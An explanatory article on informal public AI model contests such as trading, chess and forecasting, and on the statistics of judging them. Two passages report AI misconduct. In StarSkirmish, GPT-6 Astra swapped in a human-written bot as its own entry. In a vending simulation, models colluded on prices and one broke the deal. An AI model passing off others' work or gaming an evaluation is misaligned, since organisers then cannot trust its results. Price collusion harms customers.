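# What informal public head-to-head model contests can and cannot tell us

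## What are public model contests, and what are they meant to measure?

In a public model contest, several AI models do the same task and an organiser ranks them, either at an event or in a continuously updated table that anyone can watch. The entrants are mostly large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Since 2025, organisers have had these models trade, play chess and poker, negotiate over a map of Europe, forecast the news and run imaginary shops.

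Alpha Arena is a typical case. In October 2025 Nof1, a company that studies how AI behaves in financial markets, gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human intervention until 3 November. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max. All six received the same instructions, the same kind of market data and the same goal of making as much money as possible. Visitors to a website followed the trades live. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published by Nof1, describes the design.

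### Inside a contest

A *prompt* is the instructions and information that a model receives. In Alpha Arena, each model got a new one every two to three minutes. On the morning of 19 October, Claude's prompt gave a bitcoin price of $107,982.50, recent prices at three-minute intervals, a few technical indicators and the state of its account, then worth $10,258.87. Claude replied with an order to buy 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, with 20-fold leverage, meaning mostly with borrowed money. The reply also gave a price at which to take the profit ($111,000), a price at which to cut the loss ($106,361) and a confidence of 0.72.

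A language model only produces text, so other software has to place the order. This software, called the *harness* (or scaffolding, by some developers), feeds the model information, stores its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Nof1's harness gathered the market data, wrote it into the prompt and passed the reply on to the exchange. It gave the models no news, web search or record of their earlier decisions, and it did not let them enlarge or shrink a position once they had opened it.

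A *run* is one complete attempt by one model at the task, from start to final score. In Alpha Arena, a run is the whole season. Claude's bitcoin trade was a small part of one run, even though Claude held the position for 15 hours and 44 minutes, through 443 consecutive prompts, until the price crossed the target and the sale went through automatically. Each model made thousands of decisions but had only one run.

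A *baseline* is a simple comparison player that shows whether a score is any good. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news company, suggested buying and holding bitcoin as the baseline for Alpha Arena. Without a baseline, a reader can learn which of six models did best but not whether all six did worse than someone who just bought bitcoin and held it.

### The kinds of contest

Contests differ most in what determines the score. In a trading contest, the market does, and the money is real. Nof1 chose real money because it wanted the test to include the difficulty of facing other traders who try to profit from a model's orders, which never happens with pretend orders.

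In games, the rules and the opponent's play determine which model wins. The biggest venue is Game Arena, which Google opened with chess in August 2025 on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced poker and Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest and have to lie about it. By November 2026 Game Arena had ten games, including checkers, bargaining and a word-association game, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported 147,015 matches among 39 models.

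Smaller organisers run games too. In *AI Diplomacy*, a project of the online publication Every, seven models at a time each control one of the great powers of 1901 Europe. They may send up to five messages a turn, public or private, before they all submit their moves in secret. In StarSkirmish, a fan-made contest, the models write programs that play for them. Each model has an hour to write its program, and the programs then fight each other in the 1998 strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War* (Kotzer, 2026, *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*).

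Prediction leagues test how well models forecast real events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks for probabilities on questions such as where March will rank among the warmest on record, and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. It runs two formats that measure different things. For its model leaderboard, Metaculus itself puts the questions to the major models with one simple prompt. In its tournaments, outside developers enter bots for a share of $175,000 a year. Each bot is a model inside a harness its developer built, so a tournament table ranks combinations of model and harness. The spring 2026 round had 111 bots, and professional forecasters answered about a third of the same questions for comparison.

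In a simulated business, a computer program plays the customers and suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the best-known example, from the testing company Andon Labs. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and haggles with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Andon Labs has also had models run competing machines on the same street. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

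The last two kinds, single-prompt comparisons and crowd votes, rely on human judgement. In a single-prompt comparison, somebody gives several models the same request and posts the answers side by side. The programmer Simon Willison has for years asked models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and counting the Rs in "strawberry" became another common test. Usually nobody keeps score, and viewers decide for themselves which answer is best. Crowd votes collect such judgements systematically. On LMArena, a user sees two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site has compared more than 400 models in tens of millions of these pairings.

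### The organisers' case

Models are usually tested on a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Contest organisers have two complaints about these benchmarks. The first is leakage, where the questions end up on the internet and then in the text used to train models, so a good score may reflect memory. Nof1 made this its main argument, writing that static tests "are quickly absorbed into training corpora". Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena, raises the same concern and also the second complaint, that tests become too easy. Once several models score close to 100%, their scores no longer distinguish them.

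A market or a future event has no answer sheet to leak, which is why Metaculus calls forecasting "guaranteed leak-proof". That seems right as long as the question is about something that hasn't happened yet. Games avoid the second complaint because two players who both improve still produce a winner. In Google's words, "difficulty increases with the opponent's intelligence".

The argument fits some contests better than others. Chess has an enormous published record, so a model may well be recalling its first dozen moves, even if most games soon diverge from published ones. And when opponents keep improving, the standard changes, so a model can rise in the table because it got better or because the field got weaker. This is a reason to keep a fixed comparison, such as the chess program Stockfish, which Google expected in 2025 to beat every leading language model. Neither argument supports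 single-prompt comparisons, because a famous prompt is a fixed question, and Every, which called benchmarks "memes", argued that developers get good at exactly these tests because the tests spread.

Organisers also want an audience. Most people can see who won a game, but few will read a table of scores on graduate-level science questions. Kelly announced three days of livestreams with the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and the poker players Doug Polk, Nick Schulman and Liv Boeree. The builder of AI Diplomacy hoped that even a barber might care about the result. Nof1 treated publicity as part of its method because it expected more viewers to find more flaws in both the models and the contest.

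Publicity encourages bigger claims about what these contests measure. Nof1 called markets "the ultimate test of intelligence" on its website, according to Blockworks. The company was much more modest in a longer post, where it said it had expected no model to do well, listed small samples and prompt bias among the season's flaws, and said it did not aim to name a permanent best trader. Game Arena also raises a possible conflict of interest. Kelly describes the platform as independent, but Google owns Kaggle and enters its own Gemini models, which led the chess and Werewolf tables at the time. Google has published the code for the games and harnesses, so outsiders can at least inspect the set-up.

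### Capability and disposition

Contest results bear on two properties of a model that people often confuse. *Capability* is what a model can do in a given set-up. *Disposition* is how it tends to behave across situations, such as how much risk it takes or how readily it deceives.

Organisers tend to be interested in both capability and disposition. The builder of AI Diplomacy, writing for Every, wanted to know "which models were trustworthy, and which ones would win". On capability, Nof1 asked whether a language model can trade on numbers alone with minimal guidance. It also asked about disposition, including each model's "baseline stance" on risk and how stable that stance was over time. In its trials, Qwen 3 often took positions several times the size of GPT-5's on the same prompt.

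A single score cannot separate what a model is able to do from how it tends to behave. In a rising market, a reckless buyer can finish above a skilled one, and a very able model that hardly trades will finish mid-table regardless of its ability. Games add another difficulty because the rules may require the behavior in question. In Werewolf, for example, a player assigned the werewolf role has to lie. A model that lies well in that role is capable of deception, but this is little evidence of whether it would deceive a user who hadn't asked it to.

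An incident in StarSkirmish in early October 2026 bears on both properties. After its own program kept losing, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust, a much stronger program that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and entered that instead. The contest's creator, Kai McPheeters, rolled the code back and let the model continue. A few hours later, according to Kotzer, McPheeters reported that it could now beat top-tier bots. If nobody had noticed the swap, GPT-6 Astra would have received credit in the table for Nielsen's programming, so those games were worthless as a measure of capability, though they were the most interesting games of the week as evidence about disposition. Observers saw only the copying, so the frustration that the article's headline gave as the reason is a guess about what went on inside the model.

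### Four steps from a result to a belief

Suppose a model finishes a trading season with the most money. People draw conclusions of very different reach from a result like that:

1. This run went this way.
2. This model does so on average in this set-up.
3. It does so in other set-ups.
4. It will do so in a buyer's work.

Each step down the list requires additional evidence. An honest record is enough to establish how a run went. Alpha Arena did well here because it used Hyperliquid, an exchange where outsiders can confirm that each trade took place as reported. At StarSkirmish, the record had to include where the winning code came from.

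Measuring a model's average performance takes repeated runs, because luck may decide a single game or season. Epoch AI notes that the headline Vending-Bench 2 score is an average over five simulated years per model. Google planned more than a hundred matches between every pair of models for its first chess ranking and treated the livestreamed knockout as an exhibition. Nof1 had one live season and warned that early successes might be luck.

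Repeating a contest under the same conditions doesn't show whether its result holds under others. Ten thousand chess games with one prompt measure performance very precisely, but only for chess with that prompt. Testers have to change the prompt, harness, opponents or task to see whether the ranking stays the same. Plomecka and colleagues had data from 147,015 matches and still wrote that their ratings remain conditional on the models, games and match-filtering rules they used. The same limit applies to conduct. GPT-6 Astra copied a rival program during one contest, but it would take other contests and other kinds of work to find out whether it tends to do that when it is losing.

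Buyers care most about how a model will do their own work, but organisers have mostly offered analogies between games and work. Google likened planning under pressure in a game to the thinking that problems in science and business require, and Kelly wrote that Werewolf calls on the same abilities that AI agents need to work with people in a company. Both comparisons are plausible, but they are not measurements. The paper by Plomecka and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, includes a disclaimer that its results "do not constitute general commercial product claims". Trying the model on the real job is a more direct test. After Andon Labs published the first vending simulation, Anthropic had its model Claude run an actual small shop to see how the simulated results would translate to the physical world.

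## What can a single demonstration show?

Many people know these comparisons only from one screenshot or chart. A screenshot of a model getting something right shows that the model can do it at least once, with that prompt and those settings, which refutes any claim that it never could. A screenshot of a failure refutes the claim that the model always succeeds. Neither shows how often the model succeeds, which is what a user mostly wants to know. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same prompt correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday.

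How strongly a single success shows that a model can do a task depends on how easily the model could have succeeded by chance. Random guessing gets a two-option question right half the time but almost never produces a long working program.

### From one answer to a rate

The most carefully tested viral prompt came from a Mastodon user in February 2026. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Many people shared the post as proof that language models lack common sense.

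Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model once and then ten more times. (Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to many models through one service.) On the single call 11 of the 53 said "drive". In the repeats only five models were right all ten times, 33 were never right, and 15 landed in between. Some of the single answers turned out to be poor guides:

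| Model | Single call | Right answers in ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | right | 10 |
| GPT-5 | right | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | right | 5 |
| Sonar | right | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | wrong | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | wrong | 0 |

Sonar, a Perplexity model, was the oddest case. It first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the repeats it gave much the same argument but concluded "walk" each time, so its one correct answer did not show that it had noticed where the car was. For comparison, 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same two options chose "drive", about the same rate as GPT-5.

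Ten runs still prove less than Wunderlich took from them. The post calls the five perfect scorers the only reliable models and concludes that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 that never gave it. Suppose a model fails with probability *f* on every run, independently of the other runs. Its chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure is (1 − *f*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 14%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of 14%. With ten perfect runs the limit is 26%, and with a hundred it is 3%. The same sum works in reverse, which means that a model with no right answers in ten tries could still have a success rate of up to 26%. (Comparing two models takes many more runs than this.)

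Jo (2026) read too much into a perfect score over 20 runs. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts. The model failed every time with no extra instructions and succeeded every time with a full set of instructions and background facts, which Jo called "perfect reliability". When one component, some retrieved background notes, was left out, the model succeeded 19 times out of 20. Jo credited that component with the last five percentage points, a difference of only one run.

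Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used a better sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right 100 times out of 100 with a ten-line prompt that made it state the situation and the task before answering. But those runs measured the success rate for that short prompt only. When Jo tested the same reasoning steps inside the much longer prompt of a real interview-coaching product, the model scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

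A model can also be right every time for a bad reason. One that always recommends driving will pass the car-wash test even if it doesn't take into account that the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 100 questions in pairs, changing a word or two so that the hidden requirement applies in one version and not in the other. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. Each model answered each version seven times in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in every sample where the requirement applied, but it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of the samples where it didn't. Human raters made the same mistake about 10% of the time.

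On the questions most like the original, where an object has to be brought along, the ten models' accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they correctly chose driving 46% of the time on average. The viral post had therefore shown a real weakness in some models, though it was largely absent in others. These models are now several releases old.

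### The attempt that gets posted

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and 50 people try it. The chance that all 50 see it fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one person sees it succeed. Anyone who sees a success posts it, and the rest post nothing because they have nothing interesting to show. Readers then see the model succeed at a task it fails 95% of the time, even though nobody has lied.

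Embarrassing failures spread the same way. If a model is right 95% of the time and 50 people each try it once, there is the same 92% chance that at least one of them will get a screenshot of it being wrong. To interpret either kind of post, readers need to know how many attempts there were, but the poster usually knows only about their own.

Researchers sometimes select failures on purpose. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions that resemble the car-wash one, such as how to carry water with a slotted spoon. They tried each draft on a strong model and rewrote those whose trap it avoided too easily. The best of the 12 models they then tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are, so this result does not imply a 45% failure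 rate on everyday questions.

The most popular success story of 2025 also involved selection. That summer, a student named Nathan Smith gave ChatGPT $100 to invest in very small American companies for six months. After four weeks the account was up 23.8%, while the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies had gained 3.9%. Futurism called the results "pretty remarkable" but also pointed out how much Smith was doing. He supplied the trading data every day and enforced a rule to sell any stock whose price fell to a set level.

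The experiment originally included a second portfolio, run by DeepSeek. Smith, writing as nathanbsmith729 (2025) in *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?*, reported that after one week ChatGPT was up 6.72% and DeepSeek was down 18.06%, and dropped DeepSeek from the experiment. Smith was open about this, but the chart that went viral showed only ChatGPT's portfolio. If two stock-pickers have no skill and each has an even chance of beating an index, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will beat it. The true number of attempts was probably much larger than two, since other people were probably trying this too.

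The gains also depended on only a few separate bets. An update from the project's seventh week, on the technology site HackerNoon, describes a "binary bet" in which ChatGPT put $40.72, about a third of the account, into one drug company awaiting a trial result. When one announcement can move a third of the money, weeks of daily prices provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

By 6 November the account had fallen 50% from its peak. At about that time, ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, an article on the end of Alpha Arena, still reported that the Oklahoma student had beaten the market by a wide margin. In the final figures, which nathanbsmith729 (2026) published in January, ChatGPT had turned $100 into $82.88, while the same $100 in the S&P 500 would have grown to $111.68. Smith put the trades and chat logs in a public archive, *LLM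 Trading Lab*, so readers can check what happened.

Smith's experiment was a single run, so neither the first month's results nor the loss proves whether ChatGPT can pick stocks. Smith also started with GPT-4o, which is far behind today's models, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would invest the money.

### When a prompt becomes famous

Viral prompts leak into training data just as benchmark questions do, often with the right answer attached. Developers can also deliberately train on the prompt or the whole family of tasks it belongs to. The obvious check for memorization is to try lesser-known variants of similar difficulty, because a model that has learned only the famous answer should fail them.

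Counting the Rs in "strawberry" looks like the clearest case of a demonstration going out of date. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reported that most models answered two. It explained that models receive words as tokens, numbers that stand for whole words or pieces of words, and not as individual letters. Even then, the claim that models can't count letters was too strong, because GPT-4 answered correctly if the user first asked it to list the letters, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered correctly without help in about 22 seconds. McShane (2025) found in *LLM chess*, an August column in *The Spectator*, that the models current at that time coped fine.

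*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models answered the direct question correctly, but that Gemini failed in November 2025 on a variant that misspelled "strawberry" with an extra R and added a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained explicitly on the question. That may well be right, but the failed variants are weak evidence for it. They were selected from a few attempts to fool the models, so they don't give a failure rate, and a misspelled word could be harder simply because it breaks into unfamiliar tokens.

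Models may even have learned the wrong answer because the strawberry question is famous. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reproduces the written reasoning of a model that spells out the word, finds Rs in positions 3, 8 and 9, and then writes that it must be wrong because it remembers strawberry having two. It is unclear where that association came from, but it could have come from pages that repeat the wrong answer in order to mock it.

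The car-wash question has lost less of its value as a test. In a later poll on Opper's site, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking, including GLM-5, which had been right in eight of Wunderlich's ten repeats. When somebody changed the wording to ask whether to walk or "take my car", Opper recorded six correct votes out of six, so the failure depends heavily on phrasing. If developers had trained on the famous version, one would expect the opposite pattern, with models solving the original and failing on the variants. A failure on a famous prompt is also somewhat stronger evidence than it was when the prompt was new, since the model has had a chance to memorise the answer.

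Willison's pelican on a bicycle has drawn the most suspicion that developers train for the test. A text model can attempt the drawing because it is an SVG, an image written as code. Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a developer who trained for it would get caught as soon as somebody asked for other animals on other vehicles. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had denied that the company optimised for SVG art.

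Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran the test Willison had described. Seven models drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, making 1,008 drawings, and another model scored them from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Since some combinations are harder to draw than others, Castillo also estimated whether any developer's model drew pelicans on bicycles better than its other drawings would predict. GLM-5.2 had the largest boost, 0.35 points, which could have been due to chance.

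This is decent evidence against crude cheating by any one developer, but the uncertainty was around 0.6 points in either direction, so a smaller boost could have gone unnoticed. The method also compares each developer with the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained on pelicans equally, it couldn't distinguish the shared improvement from the drawing being easier. The low overall ranking makes a large shared boost less likely but doesn't rule it out.

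Castillo's test also can't detect whether a developer trained its model on SVG drawing in general, which Castillo says Google does openly. This is hardly cheating, because the model does get better at drawing, but it could help explain why the pelican drawings stopped tracking overall model quality. Willison (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that the drawings had matched the quality of models surprisingly well for about a year, but that the link was now "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but Willison did not conclude that it was a better model.

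The prompt has also become too easy. In November 2026, Playcode's *MacBook SVG Benchmark* ranked 40 models by their drawings of a laptop and kept the pelican only as "the control every model passes". Willison now uses the pelican prompt mainly to compare related models, or one model at different settings. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026), the lowest effort setting produced a plain bird for 10 cents. The highest setting took almost 14 minutes, cost $3.30, and produced the best pelican Willison had seen from any Anthropic model, with a fish in the bicycle's basket.

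## How many games does it take to tell two models apart?

Games have an advantage over viral screenshots because the organiser records every attempt, but the number of attempts can still be very small. Kaggle opened Game Arena on 5–7 August 2025 with a chess exhibition of 33 games, and BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* described it as a tournament "to crown the best" AI chess player. Whether 33 games are enough to identify the best player is mostly a matter of arithmetic that also applies to nearly every other contest.

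### Kaggle's chess exhibition

Eight language models took part: o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), Grok 4 (xAI), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) and Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI). They played a *knockout*, in which the loser of each match is eliminated. According to Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), the organisers seeded the models using preliminary test matches.

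| Round | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinal | o3 v Kimi K2 | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | o4-mini v DeepSeek R1 | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | Gemini 2.5 Pro v Claude Opus 4 | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | Grok 4 v Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4–0 |
| Semifinal | o3 v o4-mini | 4–0 |
| Semifinal | Grok 4 v Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–2 |
| Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro v o4-mini | 3.5–0.5 |
| Final | o3 v Grok 4 | 4–0 |

According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* page, a match ends once a model reaches 2.5 points, but the scores show that the models played all four games anyway. The only close match was the semifinal between Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered in Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena*. They were level after four games, and Grok 4 won the Armageddon game, a tie-break in which Black needs only a draw. o3 won all twelve of its games, as Chessdom's *o3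 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* noted. *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* gives the score of the third-place match.

Many of these games ended because a model failed to produce a legal move. Each model had four attempts, and it lost the game if the fourth failed. The harness did not supply a list of legal moves, which matters a good deal for the results. Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against o3 this way, each within eight moves. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, observed that Kimi K2 played well while it could follow known openings, but then lost track of the pieces and got their positions or moves wrong. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves also accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess contest. McShane found the play "woeful" but noted that most of the exhibition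 games did at least end in checkmate. A win in this contest could therefore mean that one model played better chess, or only that it kept track of the board for longer.

### The error in a win rate

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and ignore draws for the moment. If a model wins each game with probability *p*, its average result is *p*. A single result is 1 − *p* away from that average when the model wins and *p* away when it loses. The average squared distance, known as the variance, is

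*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent games add up, so the number of wins in *n* games has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the wins by *n* gives the win rate and divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

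For two equally strong models, the standard error of the observed win rate after *n* games is 0.5/√*n*. That is 25 percentage points after four games, about 8 after 40 and 5 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

To work out how many games a comparison needs, one has to decide how often one is willing to be wrong. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if two equal players would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. For that, the measured win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists (the test's *power*), so the true win rate should be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. The gap between the true win rate and 50% must then equal about 2.8 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

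*n* ≈ (1.4/gap)².

The table uses a slightly more exact version, which allows for the smaller standard error of an uneven match.

| True win rate of the better model | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

A model that wins 55% of its games against a rival has an advantage a chess player would care about, but it takes about 780 games to show it, which is more than a livestream can fit. With 40 games, a model with a true win rate of 60% would reach a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

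Draws and indirect comparisons push these numbers up further. If half the games are drawn and the better model wins 60% of the rest, its score is only 55%. Draws also make the results less variable, but detecting the advantage still takes twice as many games as it would without draws. If two models never play each other but each plays the same outside opponent, both win rates contain error, and it takes about 1,560 games per model to distinguish 55% from 50%.

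The formula also assumes that the games are independent, which is doubtful when the same two models play each other repeatedly. In a later Game Arena chess contest, the models unanimously favoured one opening, the Sicilian Defence (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*). Forty games that all start the same way probably contain less information than forty varied ones.

### What twelve straight wins are worth

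If two players are equally strong, the chance that a particular one wins four games in a row is (1/2)⁴, or one in 16. Either player could do it, so a 4–0 sweep happens one time in eight. One sweep is therefore weak evidence of a difference. At the 95% confidence level, four wins out of four are compatible with a true win rate as low as 47%.

Together, the exhibition's four quarterfinal sweeps were much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If the two models in each quarterfinal had been equal, all four matches would have ended 4–0 in only about one of every 4,096 exhibitions, so the field was clearly uneven.

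o3's own record was just as unlikely to be luck. A player with an even chance in every game wins twelve in a row once in 4,096 attempts. It would be fairer to ask how often *any* of eight equal players would do this, since people would have been equally impressed by a perfect record from Grok 4. The answer is still only one in 512. Applying the 95% limit to all twelve games puts o3's average win rate against these three opponents at 78% or more. So o3 really was better than Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4, taken together.

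o3 never played four of the other seven entrants, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only eight of the 28 possible pairs met. The indirect evidence on how o3 compares with Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from their two shared opponents. They did almost equally well against o4-mini, with o3 winning 4–0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro winning 3.5–0.5. Against Grok 4, o3 won 4–0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro drew 2–2 and then lost the tie-break. This suggests that o3 is stronger, but the evidence is mainly a few games against one model.

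Grok 4's reputation during the three days shows how quickly people form a view from samples like these. After it won four games against Gemini 2.5 Flash in the quarterfinal, Pinhata wrote that Grok 4 had so far shown that it didn't share the other models' limitations, such as trouble visualising the whole board. After it repeatedly lost its queen in the final, Pinhata, quoted by the BBC, wrote that "the illusion fell through". Grok 4 may have played the same way in both matches, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had given away several pieces in the quarterfinal.

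### Why the best model often loses a knockout

Suppose one model wins 60% of its games against each of the other seven, which would make it clearly the best in the field. In a four-game match it wins three or four games with probability

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.475.

The match ends 2–2 with probability 6 × 0.6² × 0.4² = 0.346, and the model then wins a single deciding game 60% of the time. Adding the 0.475 probability of winning without a deciding game, its probability of winning the match is 0.475 + 0.6 × 0.346 = 0.683. It has to win three matches, which has probability 0.683³, or about 0.32.

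The best model wins the knockout about 32% of the time. If all eight models were equal, each would win 12.5% of the time, so being the best helps, but not by very much. Lengthening each match to 40 games would raise the best model's chance of winning the knockout to about 74%.

The format is also wasteful because it eliminates half the field after one match. The exhibition couldn't rank Claude Opus 4 against DeepSeek R1, for example, because each lost 4–0 to a different opponent. Kaggle's seeding probably reduced the risk that two strong models would meet in the first round, but seeding relies on earlier games, and if there were few of those, their errors carry over into the bracket.

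### The top score among equals

Luck also inflates the leader's win rate in a table without a knockout. Suppose six equally good models each play 40 games against the same opponent, which is exactly as strong as they are. Every model has a true win rate of 50%, with a standard error of 7.9 points. Because the models are equally good, luck alone determines their order in the table. The highest of six normally distributed scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader will typically have an observed win rate of about 60%, and the last model about 40%.

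That table shows a 20-point spread and what looks like a clear winner, even though the six players are identical. The leader looks like a 60% player because readers single it out after seeing the scores. The effect grows with the number of entrants, and the top score's expected lead over the mean is 1.42 standard deviations with eight equal models and 2.16 with 40.

Significance tests go wrong for the same reason. An average player passes the usual threshold by luck about one time in 40. The chance that at least one of six average players passes it is 1 − 0.975⁶, or about 14%. An organiser can fix this fairly easily by using one set of games to choose the leader and a fresh set to measure it. The leader's score will usually fall in the second set, even if the model hasn't changed.

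### How Elo ratings work

Kaggle's official ranking came from an *all-play-all*, in which every pair of models meets, usually many times. Google had planned more than a hundred games per pair, but the organisers later mentioned "40+" in a statement in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025).

Kaggle converts the results into *Elo ratings*, numbers whose differences predict who wins. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should score

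1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A rating gap of 35 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 55% for the higher-rated model, 70 points to 60%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. Only the gaps are meaningful, since adding 1,000 to every rating would change none of the predictions.

Chess federations update a player's rating after each game, raising it if the player did better than expected and lowering it if worse. These ratings depend on the order of the games and the size of each adjustment, and *Elo Uncovered* (2023) warned that both can affect rankings of language models. Kaggle avoids the problem by fitting all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player one score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores. The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed results most probable. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count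 a draw as half a win, set the lowest-rated model to zero, and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the games and refitting the ratings.

With the best-fitting Elo ratings, each model's predicted points total equals its actual total. If every pair has played equally often, ranking by Elo therefore gives the same order as ranking by total points. The ratings also estimate how far apart the models are in strength. They can handle an incomplete schedule too, because results against shared opponents help to place a model relative to those it hasn't met.

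All this assumes that strength is one-dimensional, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out that no set of scores can reproduce circular results, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 and C beats A 7–3, each has ten points from twenty games, so all three get the same rating, and the ratings wrongly predict 5–5 in every match.

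In such a field, the ranking depends on which models enter. If a second model that plays just like B joins and breaks even with B, A ranks first because it now has two opponents it usually beats. If the new model plays like C instead, B ranks first. In a knockout, the order in which the models meet could decide the winner. According to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), rankings from a single score per model can become unstable or distorted when there are many such cycles.

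Some cycles arise by chance. If three players are equally good and each pair plays an odd number of games, with no draws, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for cycles in Game Arena's Werewolf contest, which had 31,472 games. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while the full data contained none. In that contest, at least, a single ordering fits the models reasonably well, and the cycles in the samples came from having too few games.

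### The all-play-all tables

The August 2025 table gave the same top four as the exhibition. tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025) lists o3 first, followed by Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Below them came GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had not played in the exhibition, then Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2. (The same post gives o3 a grandmaster's rating of 2,500, which is almost certainly a mistake, since Chessdom has 1686.)

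This agreement partly vindicates the exhibition. The gaps between the models explain it, because short matches are good enough when one model is far ahead. Kaggle also estimated how the models would rate against humans by having them play the chess program Stockfish at several strengths. Chessdom reports ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. If a 291-point gap means what it does among humans, o3 would win about 84% of its games against Grok 4. A model that wins 84% of its games against every opponent would win a knockout like this one about nine times in ten.

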